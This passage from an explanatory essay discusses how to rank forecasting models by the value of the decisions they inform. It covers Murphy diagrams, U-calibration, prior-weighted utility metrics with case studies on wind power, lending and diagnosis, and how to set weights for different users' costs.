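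Murphy diagrams also work for some decisions that are not yes-or-no. The hospital's choice of how many beds to prepare is a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each bed, and its total cost is the sum of the costs of getting them wrong. The hospital should prepare about 113 beds, but one of its two candidate models leads it to prepare 103 and the other 116. The first model is wrong about the 104th to 113th beds and the second about the 114th to 116th, so neither dominates. But the first model is wrong about more beds, and those beds are more likely to be needed. It would be the better choice only if errors about the last three beds cost at least roughly 19 times as much as errors about the other ten, for example because the last three required opening a new ward.

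Curves estimated from data can cross by chance. When Ehm and colleagues compare two wind-speed forecasts for a wind farm, they draw a 95% confidence band around the difference at each threshold. The band applies to one threshold at a time, so across the whole curve some differences may look significant by chance. Even so, the plot is more informative than a single score. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019), which concerns forecasts of financial losses, also suggests Murphy diagrams when the ranking depends on the choice of score.

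### Protecting the worst-affected user

A model can have a good average score and still harm some of the people who rely on it. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to rain. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says every day that the chance of rain is 50%. Another says each day either that rain is certain or that it is impossible, and is right on 80% of both the wet and the dry days. The second has the lower, and therefore better, average Brier score, 0.20 compared with 0.25.

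Suppose someone has to bet on the weather every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against rain wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Anyone who believes the first forecaster bets on rain every day and wins 40 in total. Anyone who believes the second wins only 30, mainly because that forecaster said rain was impossible on ten days when it rained. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has the same weakness, so a good result on one score doesn't guarantee that every user will do well.

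Calibration limits how much utility a user can lose by following forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. The calibration error is the sum of the gaps between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. If a user's utilities are between −1 and 1, she loses at most four times this error by following the forecasts instead of the base rate, the overall share of rainy days.

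But forecasts can be safe to follow without being calibrated, so Kleinberg and colleagues measure the worst user's shortfall directly. They define the U-calibration error as

UCal = max_ℓ [ Σ_t ℓ(p_t, y_t) − Σ_t ℓ(β, y_t) ]

where p_t is the forecast for day t, y_t is the outcome, β is the base rate, and ℓ is any proper score, written as a penalty, with values between −1 and 1. The maximum covers infinitely many scores, but checking only those with a single threshold gives an answer that is too small by at most a factor of two. In a Murphy diagram, this means finding the value of c at which the forecaster's curve is furthest above the base rate's.

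They also give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error over T days grows no faster than √T, so the worst-off user's average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero whatever the weather. The forecaster could not guarantee a slower rate of growth even if she knew the user's utility. No method can keep the growth of the calibration error itself to √T in the worst case.

The guarantee is useful to a weather service with unknown users, but doing as well as one would by relying on the base rate is a low standard. The company's base rate is 35%, and both M_1 and M_2 dominate the model that gives everybody a risk of 35%. By the company's beliefs, then, all three models have an expected shortfall of zero for their worst-affected users. A U-calibration check could stop the company from releasing a harmful model, but the company can't use it to choose among these three.

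If the company instead compares each model with the best possible treatment policy, M_1's largest excess loss is 0.075 and M_2's is 0.10. Minimising the largest regret, as Manski often does, would favour M_1. However, this depends on which values of c the company considers possible. If no clinic has a c of 0.40 or more, M_2 has no excess loss. A single clinic with a c of 0.41 would make M_1 the choice, however many clinics M_2 would suit better. Weights would at least reflect how unusual that clinic is.

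### Do explicit weights rank models better?

Schneider and colleagues study how researchers in machine learning compare models that report their own uncertainty. They call a score decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, for some set of weights, it ranks predictions exactly as their average utility would. Let S(f, y) be the score of predictions f when the outcomes are y, with smaller values better. Let θ be the unknown feature of the decision, such as c, and let π(θ) be its weight. The score is aligned if, for every possible set of outcomes, there is an increasing function h such that

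h(S(f, y)) = −∫ u_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ

where u_θ is the utility of acting on the predictions. The function h allows the score to have a different scale, but ties and order must match.

Log score, Brier score and accuracy all pass this test for yes-or-no decisions, with the weights given earlier, but calibration error fails it. For the company's models, the expected calibration error is 0.075 for M_1, 0.10 for M_2 and zero for the model that gives everybody 35%. Calibration error therefore ranks the 35% model first, even though both of the others dominate it.

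Schneider and colleagues examine two other kinds of decision. In the first, the user can accept a numerical prediction or pay a fixed cost λ to avoid relying on it, for example by asking an expert. Squared error fails the test here because it doesn't depend on the model's predicted uncertainty. The log score passes only if one excludes very small variances. Its weights are then proportional to 1/λ², so using it means assuming that asking the expert usually costs very little. In the second, the user picks the k most promising cases from a long list. None of the standard scores they consider passes, because they include errors on cases the user would never pick.

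A score fails the test if it ever disagrees with the average utility, however rarely, so a score that fails can still be useful. Schneider and colleagues therefore measured how often the rankings agree in practice. They proposed prior-weighted utility metrics, which average the utility over θ with openly chosen weights, and compared them with the standard scores. They trained ten classification models on five data sets and ten regression models on five others, using methods ranging from simple regressions to neural networks. They ranked the models by each score and by the utility of the resulting decisions.

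They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the lowest and highest median τ across the five data sets, with each median taken over 100 repetitions.

| Decision | Log score | Prior-weighted metric for that decision |
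|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Predict or abstain | −0.48 to 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| Pick the top k, classification | −0.24 to 0.55 | −0.11 to 1.00 |
| Pick the top k, regression | −0.18 to 0.72 | 0.81 to 0.96 |

For yes-or-no decisions, the new metric improved modestly on the log score, by between 0.07 and 0.15 on each data set. The improvement was often much larger for choosing whether to predict or abstain, and for picking cases with regression models. With classification models, the new metric had a τ below 0.25 on three of the five data sets.

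These comparisons favour the new metrics because Schneider and colleagues drew the costs for the test decisions from the same distributions they had used as weights. They also ran the tests with different costs. For yes-or-no decisions, they raised the most likely value of c from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The new metric's τ fell slightly but was still among the best even at 0.9. Accuracy did well when the most likely c was 0.5, as its weights would suggest. The results therefore don't seem to depend on guessing the costs correctly, though they still chose the kinds of decision to test.

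### The wind farm

The case study on wind power is a harder test because the payoffs come from real market prices. A wind farm has to offer electricity for each hour of the next day. If it produces more or less than it offered, it settles the difference at another price, which may be unfavourable. The bidding rule uses a model's forecast of production and the model's estimate of the uncertainty in that forecast. Under this rule, the farm sometimes makes no offer if the uncertainty is too high.

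Schneider and colleagues trained ten models on data from a Belgian wind farm for June to November 2024, then calculated what the farm would have earned by using each one in December. They resampled the days of December 100 times to see how stable the rankings were.

| Score | Median τ with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
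| First prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The paper describes its metrics as the only ones with a stable positive relation to payoff, but the ranges for both metrics include zero, as does the range for the log score. A metric with a τ of 0.16 puts about 58% of pairs of models in the same order as the payoff, compared with 42% for the log score. This is weak evidence that the new metrics would help a wind farm choose a model. One month's payoff is also a noisy measure of a model's quality, because a few hours with extreme prices could change the order of the models. Even an ideal score might therefore not have a high τ.

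Two case studies on lending gave somewhat better results. In one, a bank decides whether to approve each request for credit, and the costs of its errors vary from customer to customer. The metric for yes-or-no decisions was most closely related to the bank's payoff, even though the actual costs on one of the two data sets were very different from those assumed in the metric. In the other study, an investor with $15,000 picks a few loans from a large pool, and the metric for picking the top k came second.

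### Searching for a diagnosis

Schervish's result applies only to events with two outcomes. With more outcomes, no similarly simple set of decisions can be used to build every proper score, so an analyst has to specify the kind of decision before averaging over its costs. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) does this for a doctor who tests for one condition after another until she finds the one the patient has.

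Let p_k be the probability of condition k and c_k the cost of testing for it, and suppose the tests are always right. If two conditions remain to be tested one after the other, testing for k first has an expected cost of c_k + (1 − p_k)c_j, because the second test is unnecessary if the patient has k. Testing for j first costs c_j + (1 − p_j)c_k. Comparing the two shows that k should come first if

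p_k/c_k > p_j/c_j

The doctor should therefore test in order of probability divided by cost. The wasted cost is the total cost of the tests she does before the test for the true condition.

To get a score, Flores and colleagues assume that each test's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If r is the probability given to the true condition divided by the probability given to a wrong one, then averaging over the costs gives an expected waste of

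- (3 − 2r)/6 for that wrong condition if r is at most 1;
- 1/(6r²) if r is above 1.

Pandora's Regret is the average of these amounts over the wrong conditions, multiplied by 2, and it is a proper score.

Suppose a patient has condition X, and two forecasts both give X a probability of 40%. The first forecast gives the two other conditions 30% each, and the second gives them 55% and 5%. The log score rates the forecasts equally, but when an average test costs 0.5, the expected waste is 0.19 with the first forecast and 0.26 with the second. The second is worse because it often leads the doctor to test for the wrong condition first.

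Flores and colleagues tested the score on 597 image-recognition models, using pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion and scans of four eye conditions. They estimated the cost of investigating each condition, from about $75 for a specialist visit to $384 for the tests needed to diagnose melanoma. They then ranked the models by each score and compared these rankings with one based on simulated diagnostic costs.

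| Images and costs | Pandora's Regret | Log score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, estimated medical costs | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Eyes, estimated medical costs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Skin, random costs as the score assumes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Eyes, random costs as the score assumes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The figures are absolute values of Kendall's τ. With the estimated medical costs, the new score's value is only 0.02 higher than the log score's, a difference of about one pair of models in a hundred. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the confidence intervals exclude zero, but it would rarely change which model a hospital chose. The gap was much larger, 0.75 compared with 0.19, when the researchers altered how the skin models divided probability among the wrong conditions. The new score can therefore detect a fault that the log score misses, but these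 results suggest that the fault had little effect on the ranking of the unaltered models. The new score also doesn't allow for mistakes in real tests, or for one test providing information about several conditions.

### Who should set the weights?

The weight on each value of c must reflect both how many users have it and how much is at stake for them. Suppose some clinics have a c of 0.2, where M_2 is better by 0.05 per patient, and the rest have a c of 0.5, where M_1 is better by the same amount. If the stakes are equal, the company should supply the model that suits the majority. If errors do three times as much harm in the second group, M_2 is better only if more than three quarters of the clinics are in the first group. Comparing the clinics' harms in this way is an ethical judgement.

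Schneider and colleagues recommend basing the weights on expert knowledge and previous research, and checking that they imply plausible costs. They oppose tuning the weights to the data, because this might select the weights that make a particular model look best. Since someone could also choose weights to favour certain models, they advise researchers to state the weights, try alternatives and report the standard scores. They would also like researchers who propose a new method to report results for at least two kinds of decision.

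These precautions still leave the choice of weights to the researchers. It would be better to get the weights from the people who will use the models. The company could ask each clinic for its c or, if a clinic can't give one, infer it from past treatment decisions. A clinic that regularly treats patients with a 20% risk but not those with a 15% risk is acting as if its c is between those values. Past decisions may also reflect habit or a shortage of beds, so the clinic should have a chance to correct the estimate.

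The company should also publish the loss curves, so that a clinic with an unusual value of c can see how the chosen model would perform for its own patients. If the company can supply both models, it doesn't need weights, because clinics with a c below 0.40 can use M_2 and the others can use M_1.
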